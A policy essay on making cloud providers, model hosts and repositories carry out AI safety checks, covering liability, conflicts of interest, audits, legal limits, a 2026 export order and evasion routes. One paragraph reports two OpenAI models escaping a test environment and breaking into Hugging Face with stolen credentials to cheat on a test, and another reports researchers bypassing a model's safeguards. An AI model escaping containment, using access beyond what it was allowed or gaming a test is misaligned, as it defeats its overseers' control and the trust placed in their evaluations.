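Strict liability is most attractive when the firm controls the risk, the harm is easy to trace and the firm can pay. It is poorly suited to holding a compute provider responsible for harm caused by a customer's model, because the provider cannot test the model, the harm may occur years later, and the provider earns only part of the value of the computing it sells. A provider facing strict liability would probably protect itself by refusing customers. A narrower penalty for knowingly supplying an undeclared run would avoid most of these problems, but it would also give the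 provider a reason not to check whether runs have been declared.

A process duty removes that reason because the provider has to look. It also requires much smaller fines. If a check costs $50,000 and the regulator examines one customer file in ten, a fine of just over $500,000 for each omitted check makes skipping it unprofitable. The fine doesn't depend on what the provider suspects, so a provider that has completed the check gains nothing by refusing a suspicious customer. But Khan and Wright's result still applies. The provider will do only what is on the list, and the regulator has to revise the list as customers learn to evade it.

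The safe harbour in American copyright law encourages hosts to remove material whether or not the complaint is sound. Takáts proposes a different kind, in which supervisors identify banks that report well and guarantee them a period without fines. A compute provider with this protection would not be fined for serving a customer it had honestly cleared, even if the customer turned out to have lied. The guarantee would have to exclude providers that concealed what they knew, and it should expire, because a permanent one would remove the reason to keep checking.

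Paying providers for checks is most useful where a process duty would otherwise lead them to drop small customers, such as a university laboratory that earns the provider less than the check costs. The fee should be the same whether the provider clears the customer or reports it. A bonus for each report would encourage needless reports, and a fee that depended on clearing the customer would be worse. A paid provider could still do careless work, so the government would need to combine the fee with a penalty for omitted steps.

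In the earlier example of 200 large customers, the checks would cost $10 million in total. If each customer paid its provider directly, the provider would have another reason to please the companies it was checking. The regulator could instead collect a levy from large customers in proportion to the computing they rent, then pay the providers. The laboratory would pay very little, and a developer that rented 72 million chip-hours would pay much more than the cost of its own check.

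## Supervising the provider and protecting its customers

Fines and fees influence how thoroughly a provider checks its customers. They are less useful for stopping a provider from favoring some customers over others, which the largest cloud companies often have a financial reason to do.

### Cloud companies' stakes in developers

The largest cloud companies build their own AI models, own shares in other developers and sell those developers computing power. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. A month later, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, while Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion in Anthropic. Amazon, which also trains its own models, had by then committed $8 billion to Anthropic.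 Later deals have probably changed these stakes, but a $500 million fine for ignoring a breach would be small compared with such sums, equal to 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

Kirkwood (2025) reports in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that Britain's competition authority identified more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. A government would therefore struggle to find a large provider with no interest in any leading developer.

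Heim and colleagues expect the narrow scope of their scheme to limit its effect on competition, but that scope does not help a large developer whose cloud provider is also a competitor.

### Leniency, exclusion and lost secrets

Suppose a provider's classifier flags a huge job run by a developer that the provider partly owns. The provider's staff can accept the developer's explanation or ask for its training logs, but asking might delay a product their employer expects to profit from. Even honest staff might accept a weak explanation, because engineers at the two companies may work together every day.

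A cloud company that sells its own model could instead be too strict with a competing start-up, asking it for more documents, taking longer to read them, or suspending its job on thin evidence. *Delegation Rights* observes, about AI agents on online platforms, that one technical restriction can both protect safety and exclude competitors. It also describes a "hold-up" problem, in which a platform can threaten to exclude users and software makers who have invested in adapting to it, and demand a larger share of the gains. Users and software makers expect this, so they invest less. A developer that has spent months adapting its training software to one cloud's chips is in a similar position.

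The study's remedy is a conditional right of access. An agent that meets published, verifiable requirements is protected from refusal, but the platform may still exclude one that fails them. If a developer has proved its identity and shown that it notified the government, a cloud version might let the provider refuse it on safety grounds only with new evidence against it.

Checks can also give a provider commercially valuable information. When the silent developer in the opening case began training, it used 21.6 million chip-hours a month under a reservation lasting about 100 days. A cloud company with its own models could infer that a large competing model was three months away and bring forward its own release. Billing staff could have worked this out without any safety law, but a provider would learn much more about its customers' plans if a law made them declare what each job is for.

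### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Model repositories may soon have similar conflicts. In September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Up to $1 billion of that would go to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Nvidia says the site has more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*.

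The sale was still pending in late October, when NDTV published a Reuters report, *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Justice Department officials had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The inquiries may lead to no action, and Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the law required Hugging Face to test or refuse dangerous models, Nvidia would own the company that judged models from developers it has funded, from their competitors, and from groups that design their models for other companies' chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to models, clouds and chips from across the industry, but that promise would not settle disputes over whether a safety test had justifiably delayed a particular model. Even a month's delay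 might matter a great deal to a company trying to establish a new chip.

Competition authorities could address this by attaching conditions to the sale, such as the same tests and deadlines for every uploader. Otherwise, a safety regulator would have to impose those conditions later, after Nvidia had reorganised the staff and systems.

### Testing providers with planted cases

A regulator can test a provider by posing as a customer. It might create a company with a hidden owner and try to rent a large cluster, or send a serving host a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. It could upload a harmless model to a repository with a page that uses a code word for a prohibited purpose, like the code words some Civitai uploaders used. The regulator knows the right answer in each case, so it can measure how often the provider misses what it should catch.

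A few tests can expose a very careless provider, but distinguishing a mediocre provider from a good one takes more tests. The table shows a provider's chance of passing if it must catch 80 per cent of the planted cases.

| Share of real cases the provider would catch | Chance of passing with 10 planted cases | Chance of passing with 30 planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 93 per cent | 97 per cent |
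| 70 per cent | 38 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent | Under 0.1 per cent |

The regulator's tests should include lawful customers who look suspicious, such as a university laboratory with foreign funding. Otherwise a provider could pass every test by refusing anyone unusual.

Planting requests with a serving host costs almost nothing, but planting a training run is expensive. A run of 10^26 operations would take at least 28 million H100 chip-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, or $56 million at $2 per chip-hour. The regulator could instead test the identity check by reserving a large cluster and canceling before the job begins, and test the classifier by feeding the provider's software recorded readings from past training runs. Neither method would show whether the staff investigate an alarm about a real customer.

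Planted cases are also a poor test for favouritism, because the regulator cannot pose as OpenAI. It would have to re-examine the provider's real cases instead. Outside reviewers could judge all the cases involving the provider's partners and a random sample of others, with names removed. They might still recognise a customer from the size of its job, since few companies run very large training jobs.

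### Separate staff and complete records

The staff who check a provider's customers should not report to its sales team. Their manager could report to the board, and their pay should not depend on revenue. Only they should see customers' declarations. They will still need help from the engineers who run the machines, so the provider has to let technical information reach the checkers without letting customers' plans reach the sales or research teams.

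This is much harder for small companies. Five investigators at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, a trivial sum for Amazon but 5 per cent of revenue for a provider that earns $20 million. Small providers could share an outside checking service, though they would have to trust it with information about their customers.

Separate staff cannot fully remove the conflict, because the same board still benefits if they find nothing. The regulator therefore needs the underlying records as well as the provider's conclusions, and a way to tell whether the records are complete. For example, a provider with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records show that customers used 25 million and 5 million went unused, it has to explain the other 6 million. The provider may have used them for its own training, which would not appear on any customer's bill.

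That comparison requires a reliable count of the provider's chips, from purchase records or an inspection, and staff who know how much idle time is plausible. Twenty government engineers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, less than the $10 million budgeted in the earlier example for supervising five providers. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than salaries, because AI companies want to hire the same people and can offer them shares. The government would also have to keep engineers who still own shares in an AI company off cases involving that company.

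### Publishing refusal figures

Published figures would help customers and researchers notice unfair treatment. A provider could report how many customers it checked, questioned, suspended and refused, and how many of those decisions it reversed. It should give separate figures for small and large customers, and for companies in which it has a stake.

The figures will rarely prove bias by themselves. Suppose a provider checks 80 independent customers and refuses eight, then checks 20 partners and refuses none. If every customer had the same 10 per cent chance of refusal, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance that all 20 partners would pass. The regulator should treat such a result as a reason to read the files.

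Detailed figures could also reveal who the customers are. If a provider has only three customers large enough to train a frontier model and reports that it suspended one, people could guess which one. The public version could combine several providers' figures and appear after a delay, while the regulator receives the full version immediately.

### Trade secrets and personal data

A cloud provider's records contain different secrets from a model host's records. A developer that rents chips mainly worries about exposing its plans and training methods, while users of a hosted model may have typed in medical details, legal problems or a company's unpublished accounts. According to *Beyond Training*, the law on monitoring deployed models is less developed than the technology for doing it.

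A law could restrict the use of both kinds of information to safety checks and set a deadline for deleting them. It should also cover how the regulator handles them, because marking a report confidential would be of little use if a competitor could obtain it through a freedom of information request. Once confidential computing works for large training jobs, it could reduce how much the provider needs to see.

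Strict rules on use do not protect a model host from theft. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They used stolen credentials and several software flaws to reach the site's production systems. A similar break-in could do more harm at a repository that held unpublished dangerous models and copies of uploaders' passports.

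Customers cannot always choose whether they are monitored. When AWS (2026) launched Claude Fable 5 on its Bedrock service in June, it told customers that Bedrock kept their data within AWS's infrastructure. In September, AWS (2026) announced that Anthropic had made the updated Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", which is subject to extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever it is offered. A customer who disliked those rules could not avoid them by switching to another cloud. Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping customers' data for 30 days hurts its relations with them, but says it needs the data to study attacks on its safeguards.

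### Notice, reasons and appeal

A customer that loses access needs to know which rule it supposedly broke and what evidence would clear it. If the provider cites only "suspicious activity", a lawful developer has no specific claim to answer. The provider might instead say that the customer's cluster had used enough computing for a single run of 10^26 operations, and ask for proof of notification or logs showing several smaller runs.

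Explaining a shutdown immediately would sometimes help an offender, because a developer that learns of an investigation could delete its logs or move its model to another country. Banks avoid this by keeping suspicious activity reports secret from their customers, and they can usually leave the account open after filing one. A cloud provider can't hide a shutdown in the same way, because the customer will notice that its chips have stopped. The law could let an official approve a delay in giving reasons, for perhaps 14 days, after which the provider would have to explain the shutdown unless a judge extended the delay.

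Time limits matter because a ten-day suspension would cost a developer with 30,000 chips $14.4 million at the price assumed earlier. The provider should let the developer save the partly trained model before stopping the job, so that training can resume from the same point. A named employee could review the evidence within two days, and an independent engineer could hear an appeal within ten.

Someone has to pay for a suspended developer's chips while it appeals. If the provider leaves them idle, it loses the rent, and if it rents them to someone else, the developer may win its appeal and have nowhere to train. The developer could keep paying and get the money back if it wins. This would also make the provider more careful about suspending lawful customers.

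The EU's Digital Services Act already requires cloud providers to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or content that breaks their terms. Suspending a customer for an undeclared training run may fall outside that rule, because the offence is the failure to notify and the files themselves may contain nothing illegal. The Act's duty to handle complaints applies only to online platforms and exempts the smallest companies.

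### Small developers

A three-person company may have a single cloud account and no money to contest a decision. It also has fewer records than a large developer to prove what it was doing. Appeals should be free or nearly free for such customers, and a short written explanation with a few logs should normally be enough evidence.

Small companies that resell access to a model can also lose that access because of one user's misuse. Suppose an app has 5,000 users and one of them repeatedly asks for help with fraud. If the host sees only the app's account, it may suspend all 5,000. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe a partial remedy, which became generally available on 11 November. The app can attach an anonymous label for each user to its requests, so that Google can attribute a violation to one user and avoid acting against the whole project.

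This protects the other 4,999 users without telling Google their names. But the app assigns the labels, so a dishonest app could give an offender a new one each day. A host would have to reserve the milder treatment for apps that have kept their labels consistent, and a regulator could test this with planted users.

### When a required check becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. It does not normally apply to private companies, but it does when a company acts as the government's agent. A law that orders providers to check their customers may therefore turn those checks into government searches.

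The federal rules at issue in Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989) required railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and allowed them to do so in some other situations. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, encouraged them and wanted to share the results. It still allowed the tests without warrants because they served railway safety. A compulsory AI check could likewise count as a government search and still be lawful if a court found it reasonable.

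American law on child abuse images avoids much of this difficulty because it requires companies to report what they find but expressly does not require them to search. Appeals courts have generally treated scanning under this law as a private search. They have had more trouble with what officials do after a company finds something.

In United States v. Ackerman (2016), AOL's software matched one image attached to an email with a known abuse image. An analyst at NCMEC opened the email and all four of its attachments. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent and that its search had gone further than AOL's. Two appeals courts later disagreed about whether the government needs a warrant to open files that a company's software has matched but its staff have not opened. In United States v. Reddick (2018), the court allowed a detective to open them without a warrant,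 because the match had already shown what they were. In United States v. Wilson (2021), the court required a warrant.

A serving host's misuse classifier provides weaker evidence than either match did, because it estimates whether a new conversation is harmful rather than recognising a particular image by its fingerprint. Even a court that agreed with Reddick might require the police to get a warrant before reading a conversation that only a classifier had flagged. If the law required the host to run the classifier, a defendant could also challenge the scan itself. A court that found the scan unlawful might exclude the evidence, so a badly drafted mandate could protect an offender whom a voluntary check would have caught.

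Duties to keep and report usage records are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge. In California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. In United States v. Miller (1976), it held that a bank customer had no constitutional protection for the bank's own records of his account. A count of chip-hours is very similar to a bank record. The law is a little less certain for detailed readings from a customer's machines, because Carpenter v. United States (2018) required a warrant for a week of phone location data even though a phone company held it. But the Court was worried about tracking a person's movements, and readings from a company's training run reveal nothing similar.

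A duty to read customers' code or training data would be the hardest to defend, because developers keep control of the files they store with a provider, and the provider usually promises not to look at them. A careful law would let the provider report suspicious usage patterns and leave it to investigators to get a warrant for the files.

The provider also has rights. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not ask a neutral official to review the demand before they complied. A regulator that wants to inspect a provider's records needs to give the provider a way to seek such a review.

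### Europe's ban on general monitoring

The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what their customers store or to look for signs of illegal activity. It continues an older rule that the EU's Court of Justice applied in Scarlet Extended v SABAM (2011). A Belgian court had ordered an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense, and the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not allow this.

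Narrower duties can be lawful. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland (2019), the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove copies of a post the courts had found illegal, and versions with essentially the same meaning. The order had to be specific enough that Facebook did not need to make an independent assessment.

A government could probably apply the same reasoning to AI intermediaries. A duty to block exact copies of a model that a court had banned would be specific. A duty to count chip-hours for customers above a threshold would most likely be specific too, since the provider would not examine what they stored. A duty to search every uploaded model or every conversation for danger looks much more like the filter in Scarlet. A host may still choose to search, but it must then comply with data protection law, which generally gives people a right to human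 review of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected cybersecurity partners could use it.

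Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

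The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Checking the companies that held accounts would not have been enough. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the restriction could reach an American customer's foreign employees, including those who used the models indirectly through internal software. To keep serving everyone else without risking prosecution, Anthropic and its resellers would have needed to know the nationality or residence status of the person behind every request.

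The cloud resellers received their instructions from Anthropic. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces a notice that AWS posted at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time. In it, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, to support compliance with the directive, and did not mention any order addressed to AWS itself. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry service must also have removed Fable 5, because Anthropic later listed both among the services where it had to restore access.

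AWS's customers received a public explanation about four hours after the order, and about two and a half hours after the 90 minutes ran out. The notice named the affected models, said that others still worked, and linked to Anthropic's statement. It gave no date for restoration, and neither AWS nor Anthropic could have explained the evidence, because the government had not set it out in the letter. Spencer Fane says the government gave commercial customers no notice and no chance to comment when it imposed the controls or when it lifted them.

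Amazon had several interests in the case because it sold access to the models, had invested in Anthropic and made competing models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, made it identify software flaws and, in one case, obtained code demonstrating an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in discussions with officials before the order. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often consult the company about security risks.

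None of this shows that Amazon wanted the shutdown, which also cost it sales. Governments should want cloud companies to report flaws in their partners' models, and in this case Amazon was strict with its partner, not lenient. But when a competitor supplies the evidence, an independent expert should test it before the government acts. Anthropic says its own tests later found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration, though Anthropic also had an obvious interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had conducted no review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

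The government's supporters can reply that it cannot wait for a long hearing when a flaw is dangerous. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said its conduct had damaged trust. If Anthropic had refused to fix a serious flaw, a temporary order would have been defensible. But in the quoted remarks, the official does not explain why the order had to cover every foreign national, or why the government could not state its reasons in the letter.

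The legal basis was doubtful too. Commerce had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown says companies had relied on them widely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a model's answers as a "release" of its technology, since the user never sees the weights or source code. Commerce could counter that someone who collects enough answers can train a copy. A reseller that received such an order on a Friday evening would be unable to settle the question.

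Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June. Three days later, the government allowed a list of approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found Fable 5 working on AWS the next day. Most customers had gone without the model for nearly three weeks, and the government restored access before a court was likely to decide whether the model should have been withdrawn.

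The settlement left customers with a stricter model. Anthropic added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government and to cooperate on future releases. DW reports that Commerce may restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for restoring them.

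This was Anthropic's second dispute with the government in 2026. In March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026). Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation. An appeals court declined to pause the designation, but another judge blocked a wider ban on government use of its models. The earlier dispute does not prove that Commerce acted for the same reasons in June, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because Commerce's letter gave no reasons.

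In August, five senators asked the administration what standards it used to restrict models and how a company could challenge a restriction. A law could set the standards for restricting models and a process for challenges, while still allowing emergency orders. An emergency order might expire after 72 hours unless the government gave written reasons to an independent reviewer with access to technical staff. The government could send the order to the developer and the cloud resellers at the same time, with a customer notice naming the legal authority, the affected models and the review date. If the government were concerned about a single method of getting past a model's safeguards, the reviewer could ask whether blocking that method would be enough.

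## Customers who split work, move abroad or own their hardware

A provider can check only the work on its own machines. A developer may own its machines, divide a job between several providers, or rent machines in a country that doesn't require checks. It may also build a capable model that stays under the legal threshold. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model without a provider.

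### Developers that own their data centres

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Whose hardware |
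|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.3 to 2.2 million | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.0 to 2.5 million | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.8 to 1.7 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.6 to 1.6 million | Its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 615,000 | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its own group's |

On the median figures, the three developers with in-house hardware used about 52 per cent of the total, so a law that covered only commercial cloud contracts would miss roughly half of this computing. If SpaceXAI used all its chips for one run, at the silent developer's speed per chip, the run would pass 10^26 operations in less than five days, and such a law could miss it.

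As a remedy, Heim and colleagues propose treating the in-house laboratory as a customer. A company like Google has to divide its chips between competing uses anyway, which makes this more practical. Epoch AI points out that much of Google's computing power is unavailable to DeepMind because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products. A law could require Google to record DeepMind's share in the same form as a cloud customer's account. Outsiders cannot work out that share, as the wide range of estimates for DeepMind shows.

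But one department would be reporting on another. Heim and colleagues expect unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when the provider and the developer profit from the same model. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, licensing large providers and sending in government inspectors. They also mention a register of chip sales, which would show how many chips a company owned but not how it had used them. A company that does its computing in-house can keep the records, but the government has to do the checking itself. Few companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, so inspectors could visit them all.

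### Work divided between providers

A developer could split up a training run to avoid a report, as bank customers sometimes do by breaking a large payment into small ones, which is called structuring. A provider can add up the computing used by several of its accounts if it knows who owns them, but no provider sees the total when the developer splits the run between providers. Ansari adds that classifiers also become less accurate in that case.

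Splitting a training run used to be difficult because chips in training exchange data constantly and work best close together. Newer methods need much less communication between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that these methods may let more developers do advanced training, but do not reduce the amount of computing it takes. Providers still bill for the chip-hours, but each bill is smaller.

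Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold makes splitting impractical, because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above what today's models use, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten capable providers to keep each share below it. That argument is sound for a run of 10^27 operations, but the silent developer's run was barely above 10^26, so the developer could have hidden it by splitting it between two providers.

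They also want providers to measure speed as well as total computing. Suppose the silent developer had split its training among four providers, moving the unfinished model to a new one each month. Its 30,000 chips performed about 3 × 10^25 operations a month, so each provider would have seen less than a third of the threshold. But at that speed the developer would pass the threshold in just over three months, so a rule based on speed would have made each provider ask about the job.

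A speed rule fails if the developer rents 15,000 chips from each of two providers at the same time, because each provider sees only half the total speed. The government could halve the speed limit, but the rule would then cover many more customers who are just running a popular product.

Pooled records would solve both problems. Each provider could report the identity, chip-hours and computing speed of every customer above a tenth of the threshold, and a central body could add up the figures. Heim and colleagues warn that sharing such details raises problems of commercial secrecy and competition law. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft exchanged customer lists directly, each would learn which of its competitors' customers were preparing large models. It would be safer for the regulator to add up the figures and tell each provider only which customers to question.

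The pool works only if the providers have identified each customer's real owner. Otherwise, two front companies with 15,000 chips each would look like two unrelated customers. The pool also has to include almost every provider. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle controlled 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This concentration makes a pool easier to start, since four of the five companies rent out chips.

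The remaining 29 per cent still can't safely be ignored. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of around 20 million. The silent developer needed 30,000, or 0.15 per cent, and could probably have rented them from a company outside the top five. The five well-known laboratories in the table used about 6 million, which leaves most of the supply for others. Epoch AI makes the same point in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, though it expects the top laboratories' share to grow.

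### Providers in other countries

A government can usually send inspectors or enforce a court order only on its own territory, so the location of the chips matters. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) counted the cloud regions (groups of connected data centres in one area) that six large American and Chinese providers had in October 2023. They found Nvidia AI chips in 101 regions across 30 countries, with 27 of those regions in China and 22 in the United States. But eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands.

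Researchers call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", and countries whose chips are better suited to running finished models the "Compute South". Most of the world falls into a third group, "Compute Deserts", which have no public cloud chips for AI. Governments there have no local provider to delegate safety checks to.

The census counts regions rather than chips, and it leaves out Google's own chips, which by the end of 2025 matched the capacity of almost 4 million H100s. The same researchers later covered nine providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives 32 countries, and reports that 87 of the regions belonged to American companies, 39 to Chinese companies and six to European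 ones.

American companies thus ran about two thirds of the regions, many of them outside the United States. A rule that applies to American companies wherever they operate would therefore cover many more data centres than one that applies only to those on American soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), most estimates put about half of the world's data-centre capacity inside the country. Together, these figures suggest that American law could reach roughly three quarters of the world's capacity, though they cover different sets of data centres.

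A quarter of 20 million H100-equivalents is 5 million, still far more than a developer needs to escape. That is more than 160 times the silent developer's cluster, although some of it will be in small clusters or not for rent. Even Chinese companies would have about a million, based on Epoch AI's estimate that they hold just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips and whatever they rent abroad. China's disadvantage is greater at individual sites. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

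It may also be unclear who owns a foreign provider. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, describes the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Megaspeed's ownership is complex, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. An American or British regulator would find it hard to trust checks by a provider whose owners it could not identify.

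Requiring domestic companies to report on foreign customers could also conflict with foreign privacy law. For example, American law might require Microsoft to report a French customer when European law forbids the transfer. The EU's top court has overturned two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could instead report to the customer's government, if that government is an ally and agrees to share some of the information. This would also give allies a reason to adopt the same rules.

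Heim and colleagues' model for wider international agreement is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. A similar body for computing could align countries' rules and help them share information. But almost every state wants to stop terrorists from moving money, while a state that doubts the risks of AI might prefer to use lax rules to attract data centres, as Ireland used low taxes to attract multinationals. Heim and colleagues therefore discuss a "club" whose members would sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their cloud providers.

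The club would work only while its members made the best chips, and it could damage the American chip industry by cutting off customers. It would already have less to offer China. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. A small country that wants a large cluster would have much more reason to join than China would.

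Members would also have to check on one another. Avellar and Grunewald say their recommended methods for tracing exported chips could help monitor an international agreement. They rate visits to data centres as highly effective, but also describe how someone might defeat a visit. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore at least test whether the machines work.

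### Capable models below the threshold

A small model can sometimes match a larger one by using more computing on each question, for example by producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might then take only 10^24. Developers can also train an existing model further, reuse parts of other models, or enlarge a model they already have. None of the thresholds the study compares, including the EU's 10^25, counts the computing a model uses after training.

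The obvious remedy, a lower threshold, would produce many more false alarms. At the silent developer's speed per chip, 10^24 operations would take about 290 chips a hundred days and cost around $1.4 million. Providers would have to question customers of that size, including many universities and ordinary businesses. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold instead, to 10^26, because the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the computing for a typical frontier model grows from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months, so an unchanged threshold would cover more and more models that are no longer remarkable.

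A law could instead count the computing used to run models. A provider could measure this for large customers, and the count would include some of the computing that a developer shifted from training to running the model. But the highest totals would mostly come from popular services, and answering a dangerous question might take only a few hours of computing. Testing what a model can do is a better way to find a dangerous small model, and a compute provider can't do that from its usage records.

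### Open-weight models on private machines

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, there is no provider to carry out safety checks. *Beyond Training* cites a writer named Alexander, who argues that highly capable open-weight models make control through cloud companies partly obsolete because people no longer need a handful of clouds to use advanced AI. Rules aimed only at the largest clouds would leave use on private machines ungoverned.

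The usual reply is that the largest projects still need enormous clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* predicts that the big cloud companies will keep their lead, because they can copy any useful new training method and can afford the hardware. Ultra-fast memory alone often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Nobody could run a service the size of OpenAI's from private machines. The company's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 it used about half of that power to serve its models to around a billion users.

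The reply holds for rules about scale, because a company needs a provider to offer an unapproved model to millions of people, and a developer needs one to train the next frontier model. But someone who wants help with a single crime needs only one copy of a model and one suitable machine, so the objection is right about rules that try to keep a published ability away from every individual.

A cloud rule can delay misuse for longer when open-weight models trail further behind the best closed ones. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it nine months later. Until October, the host of the closed model can refuse harmful requests and close accounts. After that, a determined user can switch to the open-weight model. The nine-month delay may be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix software or screen orders for dangerous biological material.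 If the gap were only a few weeks, the same controls would burden lawful customers while delaying misuse very little.

Compute providers can still help the government check an open-weight model before its developer publishes it. If the developer trained it on a large rented cluster, the provider could report the run, and the government could require tests before release. This remedy depends on the others in this section, since it fails if the developer used a foreign provider outside any agreement or stayed under the threshold. The tests also wouldn't cover versions that other people retrain later.

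### Which rules providers can still support

Delegation suits a duty to report very large training runs, especially if regulators pool the providers' records and inspect in-house data centres themselves. It also suits rules for services that run on thousands of chips, such as a requirement to show a licence before offering a frontier model to the public. A developer could still move either activity abroad, but it would have to find a large cluster there, and a government could at least bar the resulting service from its own market.

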